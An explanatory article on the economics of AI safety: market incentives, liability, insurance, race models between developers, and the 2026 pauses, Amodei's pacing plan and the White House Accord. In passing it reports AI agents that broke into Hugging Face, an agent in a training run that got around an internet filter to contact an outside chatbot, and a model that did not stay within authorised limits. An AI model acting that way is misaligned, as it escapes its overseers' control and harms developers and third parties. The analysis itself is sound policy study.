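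Circuit breakers can make things worse when each party installs its own. The ten banks' limits worked like private circuit breakers, each meant to contain one bank's losses by making that bank sell. If each of the ten hospitals programmed its system to shut down the AI tool whenever another hospital reported a fault, a single false report could shut down the tool at all ten on the same day.

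## Market pressure, liability, insurance and minimum standards

A developer that would rather risk a breakout than stop a test is acting in its own financial interest, because most of the damage would fall on outsiders. Its decision changes only if it bears more of the cost of that damage. Customers can shift this cost to the developer by paying less for unsafe models, courts by awarding damages, and insurers by charging careless developers more. Governments can also require a minimum level of care.

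### How much safety companies buy for profit

Some safety spending pays for itself. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing businesses. One example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency then loses customers' trust or pays a fine, while the provider loses nothing directly. The companies make their decisions in this order:

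1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety, for example by collecting training data that teach the model to avoid such advice.
2. Each business bargains with the provider over its access fee.
3. Each business decides how much more safety training to pay for, using its own data.
4. The businesses decide how much to produce, and compete for customers.

A business's cost per unit of output is

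*c* = *a* + *b* / *N*^β

where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* is how expensive accidents are, *N* is the effective amount of safety data and β is how quickly more data reduces accidents. If β is 0.5, a business needs four times as much data to halve its accident costs, and 16 times as much to cut them to a quarter. The data come from both companies:

*N* = *k* + *n*^ρ

Here *k* is the business's own data and *n* is the provider's. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data suit a travel agency's questions less well than the agency's own data do.

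Tsoy finds that competing businesses generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, including the provider's. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals, and it ignores the profit they lose. The warehouse owners bought too many alarms for a similar reason, but the agencies' spending does make the product safer.

Too much for the industry isn't necessarily too much for everyone. The following figures apply Tsoy's formulas to five businesses, with β = 1 and a provider that leaves part of the safety training to them:

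| Similarity of the businesses' products | Safety data compared with the level that maximises industry profit | Compared with the best level for companies and consumers together |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) | 53% more | 3% less |
| High (0.8) | 91% more | 9% more |

The last column includes what consumers gain from cheaper products but not any harm that accidents do to them. Competition also reduces the level of safety that each business chooses, because when more businesses enter the market, each sells less and so gains less from lowering its cost per unit.

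The provider's safety data make every business's chatbot safer, but the provider recovers only part of that benefit through fees. If it can bargain for half of the gain, the businesses pay a flat subscription, and ρ is 0.5, it collects a quarter of the safety data that would maximise industry profit. It collects even less if the businesses pay per use. They would be better off paying the provider to collect more data, but each negotiates its own fee.

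The businesses can make up this shortfall with their own data, so it doesn't always make the chatbots less safe. But doing so wastes money, since five agencies separately pay for training that the provider could have done once. A business that uses an open-weight model instead gets no extra safety work from a provider, and Tsoy concludes that its overall level of safety is generally lower.

### What a minimum standard changes

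The effect of a minimum standard depends on which company it covers, because the businesses adjust to what the provider does. Suppose each business wants 10 units of effective safety data and the provider supplies 4.

| Rule | Provider supplies | Each business adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Provider must supply at least 7 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Provider must supply at least 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
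| Finished chatbot must have at least 12 | 4 | 8 | 12 |

Requiring 7 units from the provider does not increase safety, although it can save the industry money. A standard for the finished chatbot increases safety if it exceeds what the businesses would have chosen anyway. A subsidy can also correct the provider's shortfall, and Tsoy suggests that taxes on the companies that benefit could pay for part of it.

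Neither kind of standard lowers safety in this model. However, in an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, with one provider and one business, a weak standard could reduce safety. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining, so the danger of a weak standard depends on assumptions that nobody has yet tested on real AI companies. Very strict standards have a clearer drawback because they cut profits, and businesses may stop using the AI model or the provider may leave the market.

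Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, which is the model's most important limit. The formula for accident costs applies to errors that are common enough to follow a statistical pattern and expensive for the business that makes them. If an attacker uses the same language model to break into a hospital, the travel agencies lose nothing, so they have no reason to pay more for a model that is less useful to attackers. The finding that competition encourages safety therefore can't be extended to such attacks.

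Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* makes a similar distinction between accidents that harm customers and accidents that harm third parties. Trout argues that AI companies already have good commercial reasons to stop their models from inventing facts, because unreliable models put customers off, but that preventing a rare disaster brings little competitive advantage. He cites a survey in which about 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The survey is evidence of what researchers think, but it doesn't measure how much companies should spend.

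### Liability for other people's losses

Liability law can make a developer take harm to strangers into account. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance of causing €10 billion of damage, and a €50 million safeguard would lower that chance to 0.2%. The safeguard reduces the expected damage by €80 million, which is more than its price, so a developer that has to pay for all the damage buys it.

Now suppose the developer owns only €2 billion. It can't pay out more than that, so the safeguard reduces its expected payments by only €16 million, and the developer doesn't buy it. The legal economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem, because a court can't collect money a company doesn't have. In this example, liability gives the developer enough financial reason to buy the safeguard only if it has at least €6.25 billion to lose.

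Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, whose model Trout discusses, point out that bankruptcy can cost owners the company's future profits as well as its current assets. If those profits are worth €5 billion, the owners have €7 billion at stake. The safeguard is then worth €56 million to them, so they buy it. But suppose that spending the €50 million makes the company 0.2 percentage points more likely to run out of money. That would cost the owners another €10 million in expected future profits, and the safeguard would no longer be worthwhile. Trout thinks many AI start-ups are in this position, because they fear falling behind their rivals more than a rare accident.

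To estimate how many developers are judgment-proof, Trout considers a claim of $20 billion, roughly the most that insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it, but many start-ups could not. Trout put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $2 billion in 2025, but Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) put it above $65 billion at the end of July, citing a source. Revenue isn't the same as money available for damages, but a $20 billion claim is probably less of a threat to the largest start-ups than it was.

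Larger disasters remain a problem. An engineered epidemic could cause losses in the trillions, more than any developer could pay. Victims also have to show who caused the harm, and Trout doubts they could when many AI systems cause it together.

In Tsoy's model, how existing liability is divided between an AI provider and its customers does not affect safety, because the provider passes its share on through higher fees. Making them liable for harm that neither paid for before can increase safety, but only if training can prevent much of that harm. Otherwise the extra liability mainly reduces profits, and the companies may invest less.

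### When insurers can act as regulators

Compulsory insurance can correct the judgment-proof problem. The developer with €2 billion wouldn't choose to insure against the full €10 billion of damage, because a fairly priced policy would cost €100 million and without it the developer expects to pay only €20 million. If the law requires the policy, the developer buys the safeguard because it cuts the premium by €80 million, to €20 million. Trout reports strong evidence that companies with limited assets take less care over environmental hazards, and cites Judson Boomhower's study of drilling, in which an insurance mandate improved outcomes.

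The insurer has to be able to check that the safeguard exists and works. Otherwise moral hazard may outweigh the benefit, since the insured developer no longer pays for the damage. Insurers try to prevent this by inspecting their customers, adjusting premiums and refusing to cover careless ones. US car insurers also jointly fund an institute that crash-tests cars and publishes the ratings.

Insurers can also reduce companies' liability without making anyone safer. Some cyber insurers, for example, have hired lawyers who help companies bury damaging information. Trout therefore favours clear and strict liability. If a company has to pay whether or not it was careless, it gains less by hiding evidence of carelessness.

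Trout expects insurers to make the most effort when they cover a few large companies against enormous losses. They can't wait for accidents to provide data, because the first one might ruin them. But existing policies almost always exclude losses from warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. The article proposes a law that would require major AI developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single specialised mutual (an insurer owned by its policyholders). Developers could not meet the requirement by insuring themselves through a subsidiary.

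A mutual could also pay for research that no developer would fund alone. Suppose a research programme costs €100 million and would save each of five developers €40 million. The mutual could charge each of them €20 million, leaving all five better off. Membership would have to be compulsory, because a developer that stayed out could still use the published results.

Developers also share a reputation, so they have a reason to police one another. US nuclear operators saw that they had the same reason after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, grades them and collects good practice. They also set up a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which sells policies only to INPO members and bases premiums partly on INPO's inspections. According to Trout, this self-regulation became unusually effective.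 It also had government power behind it. INPO once brought about the dismissal of a plant owner's top executives by passing damning information to the federal regulator, which can revoke a plant's licence.

The nuclear history is weaker evidence for insurance than it first appears. When the accident happened, operators already had liability insurance from another company, and since 1975 the federal Price-Anderson Act had required them to share the excess losses from any major accident, with payments due only afterwards. Neither arrangement had led them to create INPO. Trout takes this as a reason to prefer a mutual that collects premiums in advance, but fear after the accident explains INPO's creation at least as well. AI developers also compete with each other, whereas most nuclear operators were regional utilities that didn't compete for the same customers and could therefore share safety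 information with little commercial risk.

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, though the company did not fund the research. The article acknowledges that insurers struggle to price dangers nobody has thought of yet, and that no commercial insurer could cover human extinction. Insurance can at best reduce that risk indirectly, if the precautions that prevent smaller disasters also help prevent the largest ones.

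### Deductibles and single insurers

Even fairly priced insurance can leave parties too careless when losses spread between them. An insurer rewards a policyholder for lowering its own risk, but not for lowering the risk to a neighbour that another company insures. Muermann and Kunreuther show when a deductible, which leaves part of every loss with the policyholder, can correct some of this. For two identical parties, it is worthwhile only if

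(1 − *p*)² × *L* > (1 − (1 − *p*)²) × *g*

where *L* is the loss, *p* is each party's own chance of causing it when fully insured, and *g* measures how steeply the cost of further protection rises.

In the earlier example with a loss of 100, each party started with a 20% chance of causing it and cut this to 12.7%. The left side of the formula is 76 and the right side is 286, so a deductible would do more harm than good. If each party had started at 10%, it would have cut its chance to 1.8%. The two sides would be 96 and 43, and a deductible would help. A small deductible makes the parties more careful in both cases, but in the first case the extra care isn't worth the uninsured risk they would bear.

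The deductible also has to be compulsory, because an insurer could otherwise attract customers by offering full cover. For terrorism, Lakdawalla and Zanjani recommended the opposite, subsidising insurance, because guarding one target diverts attackers to others. Both situations arise with AI, so a law that increased insurance could discourage banks from buying defences that only divert attackers, but it could also discourage developers from adopting safeguards that protect everyone.

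A single insurer can also solve the problem. If it covers both neighbours, it saves money on both when one takes more care, so it can offer a larger discount. Muermann and Kunreuther cite a study of buildings insurance in Switzerland, where 19 cantons had a public monopoly and seven had competing insurers. The monopolies charged 70% less for similar policies, spent substantially more on fire prevention and had much lower rates of damage. The cantons may have differed in other ways, but the result supports Trout's preference for one specialised insurer. Where insurers compete, a building code can require the same precautions from everyone.

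### Laws that bind AI developers

Current AI laws rely more on assessment and disclosure than on compensation. Trout notes that legislators in several US states have recognised that AI could cause catastrophic harm and have moved to write that recognition into law.

| Law | Status | Harms that developers have to consider |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Copyright infringement for all such models, and large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society for the most capable |
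| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Catastrophic harm from the most advanced models |

The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to tell businesses that build on it about its abilities and limits. This information helps the travel agencies in Tsoy's example decide how much safety training to add. Free and open-source models are exempt from this requirement unless they are among the most capable. Developers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

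California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the act's starting date. Illinois' SB 315 also requires audits, which address the assumption behind all of Tsoy's results on standards that the regulator can tell whether a company complies.

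Other Californian laws deal with compensation. SB 243 lets people sue companion chatbot operators that break its safety rules, so operators have to take some harm to their own users into account. AB 316 stops a company from arguing in its defense that its AI acted autonomously. This also preserves existing liability to third parties, such as a company whose servers an AI agent has broken into.

The effect of these laws on a developer's decision also depends on the size of the fines. SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation, at most a thousandth of the damage in an incident that meets its $1 billion threshold. A developer would not buy a €50 million safeguard to avoid a fine of that size, although it might do so to avoid the bad publicity. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, which is €1.8 billion for a developer with a turnover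 of €60 billion. Avoiding a 3% chance of that maximum fine would justify the safeguard.

But these are fines for breaking the rules, and they don't rise automatically with the damage. A developer that follows every rule and still causes a disaster pays no fine. Its victims have to rely on ordinary liability law, and they can't recover more than the developer and its insurers can pay.

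## Whether rival developers slow down without a binding rule

The EU, Californian and New York laws make developers test their models and report problems, but none limits how fast a developer may advance. A developer can still choose pacing, which means advancing AI capabilities no faster than safety work can keep up, but competition makes this hard to do alone.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives an early model of this problem, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins, and its system causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and each thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as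 a disaster, then each of the *n* teams chooses *s* = *µ*/*n*, provided that *µ* is less than *n*. When *µ* is 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

Each team in this model chooses its level of safety once. Real developers can watch one another and change speed, so a developer might slow down because it expects its rivals to do the same.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

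Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can respond to each other. Each firm can develop at any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed) and can change its speed at any time. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no risk while both firms' capabilities are at or below the threshold. If either firm exceeds it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk stays the same or grows as the more capable firm moves further above the threshold.

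Before any disaster, a firm with capability *A*ᵢ and a rival with capability *A*ⱼ earns profit at the rate

exp(*αA*ᵢ − *βA*ⱼ)

*α* is how much a firm's own progress raises its profit, and *β* is how much its rival's progress lowers that profit. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms earn more when they advance together.

Suppose the firms are level with each other and exactly at the threshold. If both develop at speed *g*, they stay at the threshold and face no risk. Their profits grow at the rate *g*(*α* − *β*), and they discount future profits at the rate *r*. As a multiple of its current yearly profit, each firm is worth

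*P* = 1 / (*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*))

If both race at full speed, profits grow faster, at *α* − *β*, but a disaster may end them. With a constant yearly risk *λ*, each firm is worth

*R* = 1 / (*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*)

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if the first denominator is no larger than the second, which simplifies to

(1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) ≤ *λ*

The left side is the profit growth the firms give up by pacing together, and the right side is the risk they avoid. If the risk grows during the race, Fudenberg and Koh replace *λ* with the effective hazard, which is the constant risk that would give racing the same value as the growing risk does.

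If the unit of time in one of their examples is ten years, *α* is 20% a year, *β* is 10%, *r* is 30%, *g* is one half, and the effective hazard is 9%. By pacing, the firms give up 5 percentage points of annual profit growth to avoid a 9% annual risk of disaster. Each firm is worth 4 years of its current profit if both pace, and 3.45 years if both race. If the risk stays at 9% a year, two firms that race for ten years have a 59% chance of causing a disaster.

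### When firms race even though pacing pays better

A firm that slows down alone gives up more than one that slows down together with its rival. In the example, halving its speed costs it 10% of profit growth a year, or (1 − *g*)*α*, because its rival keeps gaining on it. When both slow down, each gives up only 5%. These two figures separate three regions:

| Effective hazard | What can be an equilibrium | Example | Value of racing | Value of pacing |
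|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Only racing | 3% | 4.35 | 4.00 |
| 5% to 10% | Racing or pacing | 9% | 3.45 | 4.00 |
| Above 10% | Only pacing | 12% | 3.13 | 4.00 |

In the middle region, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Suppose a firm at the threshold has a small lead, which its rival could close in two years if the leader paced. If the leader expects both firms to race after the rival catches up, pacing until then is worth 3.40 years of profit and racing from the start is worth 3.45, so it races. But if it expects the rival to start pacing after catching up, pacing is worth 3.70, which is more than racing.

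In the pacing equilibrium, the trailing firm goes at full speed until it catches up, while the leader waits. A firm that slows down unilaterally reduces the risk only if it is ahead. If the two firms are level and one keeps racing, the other's pause does not reduce the risk, because the risk depends only on the more capable firm.

Pacing also has to start before safety falls too far behind. Firms already above the threshold have to pause and bear some risk until safety catches up. With a constant risk of 9% a year, the two firms in the example would wait up to about 15 months. If safety took longer to catch up, both would rather keep racing.

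These regions apply when each firm considers only the current capabilities and the current threshold. Firms could also make threats, for example to race forever if the other ever speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh show that even threats cannot prevent a race if the firms start level at the threshold, the effective hazard is in the lowest region, and the firms discount the future heavily enough.

### Capabilities that rivals can't see

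Firms often use a model internally before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed delay, during which a new model is invisible to the rival and produces neither profit nor risk. A firm that secretly starts racing can therefore build up a lead before its rival responds.

Whatever the delay, the firms can't sustain pacing in the lowest of the three regions and can in the highest. In the middle region, they can sustain it only if the delay is short enough. With the example's figures and a constant risk, they can sustain pacing with a delay of up to six years if the risk is 9% a year, ten and a half months if it is 6%, and five months if it is 5.5%. Secrecy therefore does the most harm to pacing when the firms only slightly prefer it to racing.

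Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about information. In their two-team example, revealing both teams' capabilities to each other raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%, because teams that learn they are close cut back on safety to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that states compete less when they discover they are far apart but may compete harder when they discover they are close.

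The two models reach different conclusions partly because the parties can do different things with the information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, they can only use it to decide how much risk to take in a single race. In Fudenberg and Koh's, they can use it to punish a rival that speeds up, which gives the rival a reason not to. Outside evaluators' reports on unreleased AI models are therefore more useful if developers have already agreed how to respond to them.

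### Disasters the firms survive and harm to others

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, every disaster ends both firms' profits, so they have a strong reason to be careful. Many serious AI incidents wouldn't do that. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stayed in business and released a new flagship model within two months. If only half of all disasters ended the firms' profits, a 9% yearly risk of disaster would count as only 4.5% in their calculations, which is below the 5% limit, so the firms would race.

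The firms also care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms gave any weight to society's losses. The effect of ignoring those losses is clearest in the lowest region. At an effective hazard of 3%, racing is worth 0.35 more years of profit to each firm than pacing, or 0.7 for the two combined, but the race has a 26% chance of causing a disaster within ten years.

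Whether such a race does more good than harm overall depends on the size of the disaster. If later losses are discounted at 30% a year, the rate the firms use, the race is equivalent to a 9% chance of an immediate disaster. Racing then does more harm than good if a disaster would cost outsiders more than about eight years of one firm's current profit, though this leaves out customers' gains from faster progress, which could be large. Firms that respond perfectly to each other would still race unless liability or a binding rule made them count outsiders' losses.

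### More than two developers

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies larger groups. Its model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate AI engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. Faster development makes a lab more likely to win a commercial prize but leaves less time for safety research.

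A common rule that maximises the labs' joint payoff accepts another month of delay if it lowers the cumulative risk by at least *r*, the monthly discount rate. A lab deciding alone accepts the month only if the fall in risk is at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *N* is the number of labs, *κ* is how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The first term is *Nr* because each lab counts only one *N*th of the risk that its own speed adds. The second comes from winning the prize at the other labs' expense, which the common rule ignores because one of the labs wins it in any case. Gan uses three labs, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5. A lab deciding alone then requires a reduction of about 8.3%, 33 times as much as the common rule does.

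| | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose *κ* so that three labs would race at the speed in that scenario, so these percentages aren't forecasts. If the starting figure is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4%. The direction of the results is more informative than their size, and it suggests pacing gets harder as more labs reach the frontier.

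Gan also estimates the effect of one lab slowing down alone. If it nearly stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is only 27% of the reduction that the common rule would achieve.

Gan concludes from the same model that a voluntary pledge to go slowly wouldn't hold, since each lab would gain by speeding up again. This depends heavily on the assumption that each lab chooses one share of computing power and keeps it for the whole period, so a lab that breaks the pledge never faces a response. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such responses can sustain pacing. Three labs that could monitor one another might therefore do better than Gan predicts.

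In Gan's model, publishing every research finding immediately would remove the incentive to race. No lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would advance all of them equally, so the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. The model also covers only the risk of AI acting against its developers' intentions and leaves out misuse of published capabilities, which was the main problem with open-weight models.

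### Whether safer methods invite more speed

In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* that compulsory safety equipment in cars hadn't reduced road deaths, because better-protected drivers took more risks. Some of his data suggested that the equipment had saved people in cars at the expense of pedestrians. Economists call this response offsetting behaviour, though later studies generally found a smaller effect than Peltzman did. AI developers could likewise use a safety advance to go faster.

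In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a safety advance can affect pacing in two opposite ways. First, it can make the threshold rise faster, which favors pacing. Suppose *g* increases from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example. Firms that pace can now advance at 80% of full speed, so they give up less by not racing. The lowest effective hazard at which pacing is an equilibrium falls from 5% to 2%, and the highest at which racing is an equilibrium falls from 10% to 4%. At an effective hazard of 3%, pacing therefore becomes an equilibrium, worth 4.55 years of profit compared with 4.35 for racing.

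Racing is also still an equilibrium, because 3% is below the new upper limit. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a risk that starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold. If that risk rises slowly enough, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. Faster safety research therefore makes pacing more attractive, but the firms may still need a way to agree on it.

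The second kind of advance, which might include better containment of AI agents, makes it less dangerous to be above the threshold. Suppose such a measure cuts the yearly risk of racing from 6% to 4%. If the firms were already racing, it reduces their risk by a third. But if they were pacing, the risk of racing is now below the 5% limit, so they start to race and their risk rises from zero to 4%. The measure makes racing safer but also more attractive. Many real measures do some of both, and it may be hard to tell in advance which effect is larger.

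Gan finds that labs which are already racing offset only part of the benefit of better safety methods. In one case, safety research becomes 25% more productive. If the labs kept spending 50% of their computing power on capability research, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Instead they raise that share to 61%, and the chance falls only to 66%. With larger improvements, labs offset between 26% and 34% of the benefit, so better methods remain worthwhile.

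Emery-Xu and colleagues model states that must trade safety against performance, and find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. A state in such a race gains more from using a safety advance to move faster. In Gan's model, doubling the effect of a head start raises the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 81%, and halving it lowers the chance to 49%.

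### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Several developers' safety policies take their rivals' behaviour into account. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

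Anthropic's policy makes some sense in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because a pause by a firm that isn't ahead removes no risk. But a rival of equal strength can also infer from the policy that Anthropic may keep going, and joint pacing works only if firms of equal strength expect each other to hold back.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed. It would also have to announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework the same year that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

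Such conditions can support restraint. Fudenberg and Koh show that two firms can keep pacing because each will race if the other does, as long as both do at least as well by pacing as by racing. The developers' clauses are a weak version of this threat because they cover safeguards more than speed, and each company judges for itself whether a rival has fallen short. A company that misjudges its rival could weaken its own safeguards unnecessarily, and the rival could then use that to justify weakening its own.

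In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. They took their opponent's previous choice into account, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. This suggests that people respond to rivals when making safety decisions, but the experiment doesn't show how strong this tendency is in companies, which have boards, lawyers and much more to lose than the participants did.

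### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI slowed down several times in 2026, though no law required it to. According to its own *Path to Astra*, the company paused some of its training for two weeks in August, after the Hugging Face breach, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 3 September it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model.

OpenAI stopped again later that month. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that an agent in a training run got around a filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused other training of its most capable models and any use of them that involved tools. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra's public release, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised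 limits in internal tests.

Competitors kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, at first with restricted access. On 7 September, Astra and Fable 5.1 were tied for first on the index published by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. By the end of the month, Opus 5.5 scored five points higher than either had.

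OpenAI's pauses didn't stop other developers from releasing new models, but these releases don't show that rivals took advantage of the pauses. Developers spend months preparing a model, and Opus 5.5 came out before the late-September pause. Anthropic had also suspended some of its own riskier training for several weeks in the summer, and Meta said in September that it had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

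OpenAI also had its own reasons to pause, since its agents had broken out of its systems. Such reasons can lead a developer to fix a specific fault, but they give it much less incentive to stay slow afterward so that safety research across the industry can catch up.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive asked for that second kind of slowdown. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and that the Hugging Face breach showed what more capable agents might do. He wrote that developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities. He didn't ask companies to stop training models altogether.

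His plan has three steps:

1. Developers give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that the evaluators can check safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including ways to verify compliance.

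Anthropic committed to the first step alone. This step doesn't slow anyone down, but Fudenberg and Koh point out that evaluators inside a company can shorten the time it could race unnoticed. This would happen only if rivals learned what the evaluators found.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry should pace frontier development and promised to give evaluators access too. Elon Musk of xAI also expressed support, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he said research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, withholding them would make pacing harder to sustain, because companies would keep advancing while their rivals saw less of their capabilities.

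The companies also have commercial reasons to keep going. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft for a possible stock-market listing and that xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its development.

In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He also defended the idea that competition can spread good practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When job candidates choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

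This evidence comes from an interested party, but it is plausible that rivals would copy practices that are easy to adopt. It is less plausible that they would copy a slower pace, since that means giving up some of the reward for moving fast. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is itself racing towards superintelligence and so induces others to race. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the field.

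The same essay proposes legislation with five principles: risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing the frontier. Anthropic says it has taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily, but the industry's best-known advocate of pacing doesn't expect voluntary action to be enough.

### The White House Accord

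On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company is to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models, have an internal team check that these controls work, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards.

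The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Gan concludes that it won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from arriving early. It could still lower the risk of catastrophe if the audits make labs spend more on safety. In the model, raising safety's share of computing power from 5% to 25% at every lab lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, even though the labs also put more into capability research. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4%.

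The audits could also help rivals trust each other, an effect Gan's model leaves out. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish the results, so a company may learn nothing about whether a rival is racing if only that rival's board sees the audit.

The signatories could try to add a limit on development speed to the accord at one of their regular meetings, but such an agreement among competitors might break competition law. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. The accord leaves open whether its four layers should later become law. Writing them into law would make the controls and audits compulsory but would not limit how fast each company develops AI.

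### Who gains from a speed limit

Critics of binding rules, including the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz and the writer Cory Doctorow, warn that government intervention could mainly protect the companies that already lead the market. The economic models give this objection some support. Gan's common rule maximises the labs' joint payoff, and in Fudenberg and Koh's example both firms earn more by pacing. Neither model includes what customers lose when better AI arrives later. Leading developers' support for a speed limit is therefore weak evidence that it would benefit the public.

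One reply is to exempt smaller companies. According to an article in Lawfare, Amodei has repeatedly asked lawmakers to exempt young companies that don't work at the frontier. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes thresholds in Anthropic's proposed rules, which limit the main duties to developers of models that could cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic wants to review these thresholds at least once a year and eventually base them on capabilities instead of computing power, because dangerous models will probably need less computing power over time.

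Thresholds protect a start-up that builds a booking assistant, but not a well-funded challenger that wants to overtake OpenAI, because it would cross them just as it became a serious competitor. A speed limit could avoid this by applying only to the most capable developers. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the firm that is behind may go at full speed until it catches up, so the leader can't use pacing to keep its lead. But more companies then reach the frontier, which in Gan's model makes each of them race harder if the rule is ever lifted.

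### Whether China would overtake a slower industry

The other objection is that a rule binding only American companies would let Chinese ones catch up. Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a post on the blog The Algorithmic Bridge. The post also cites the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI and keep the country out of global governance. If Chinese leaders share that view, they are unlikely to slow down at the request of American companies.

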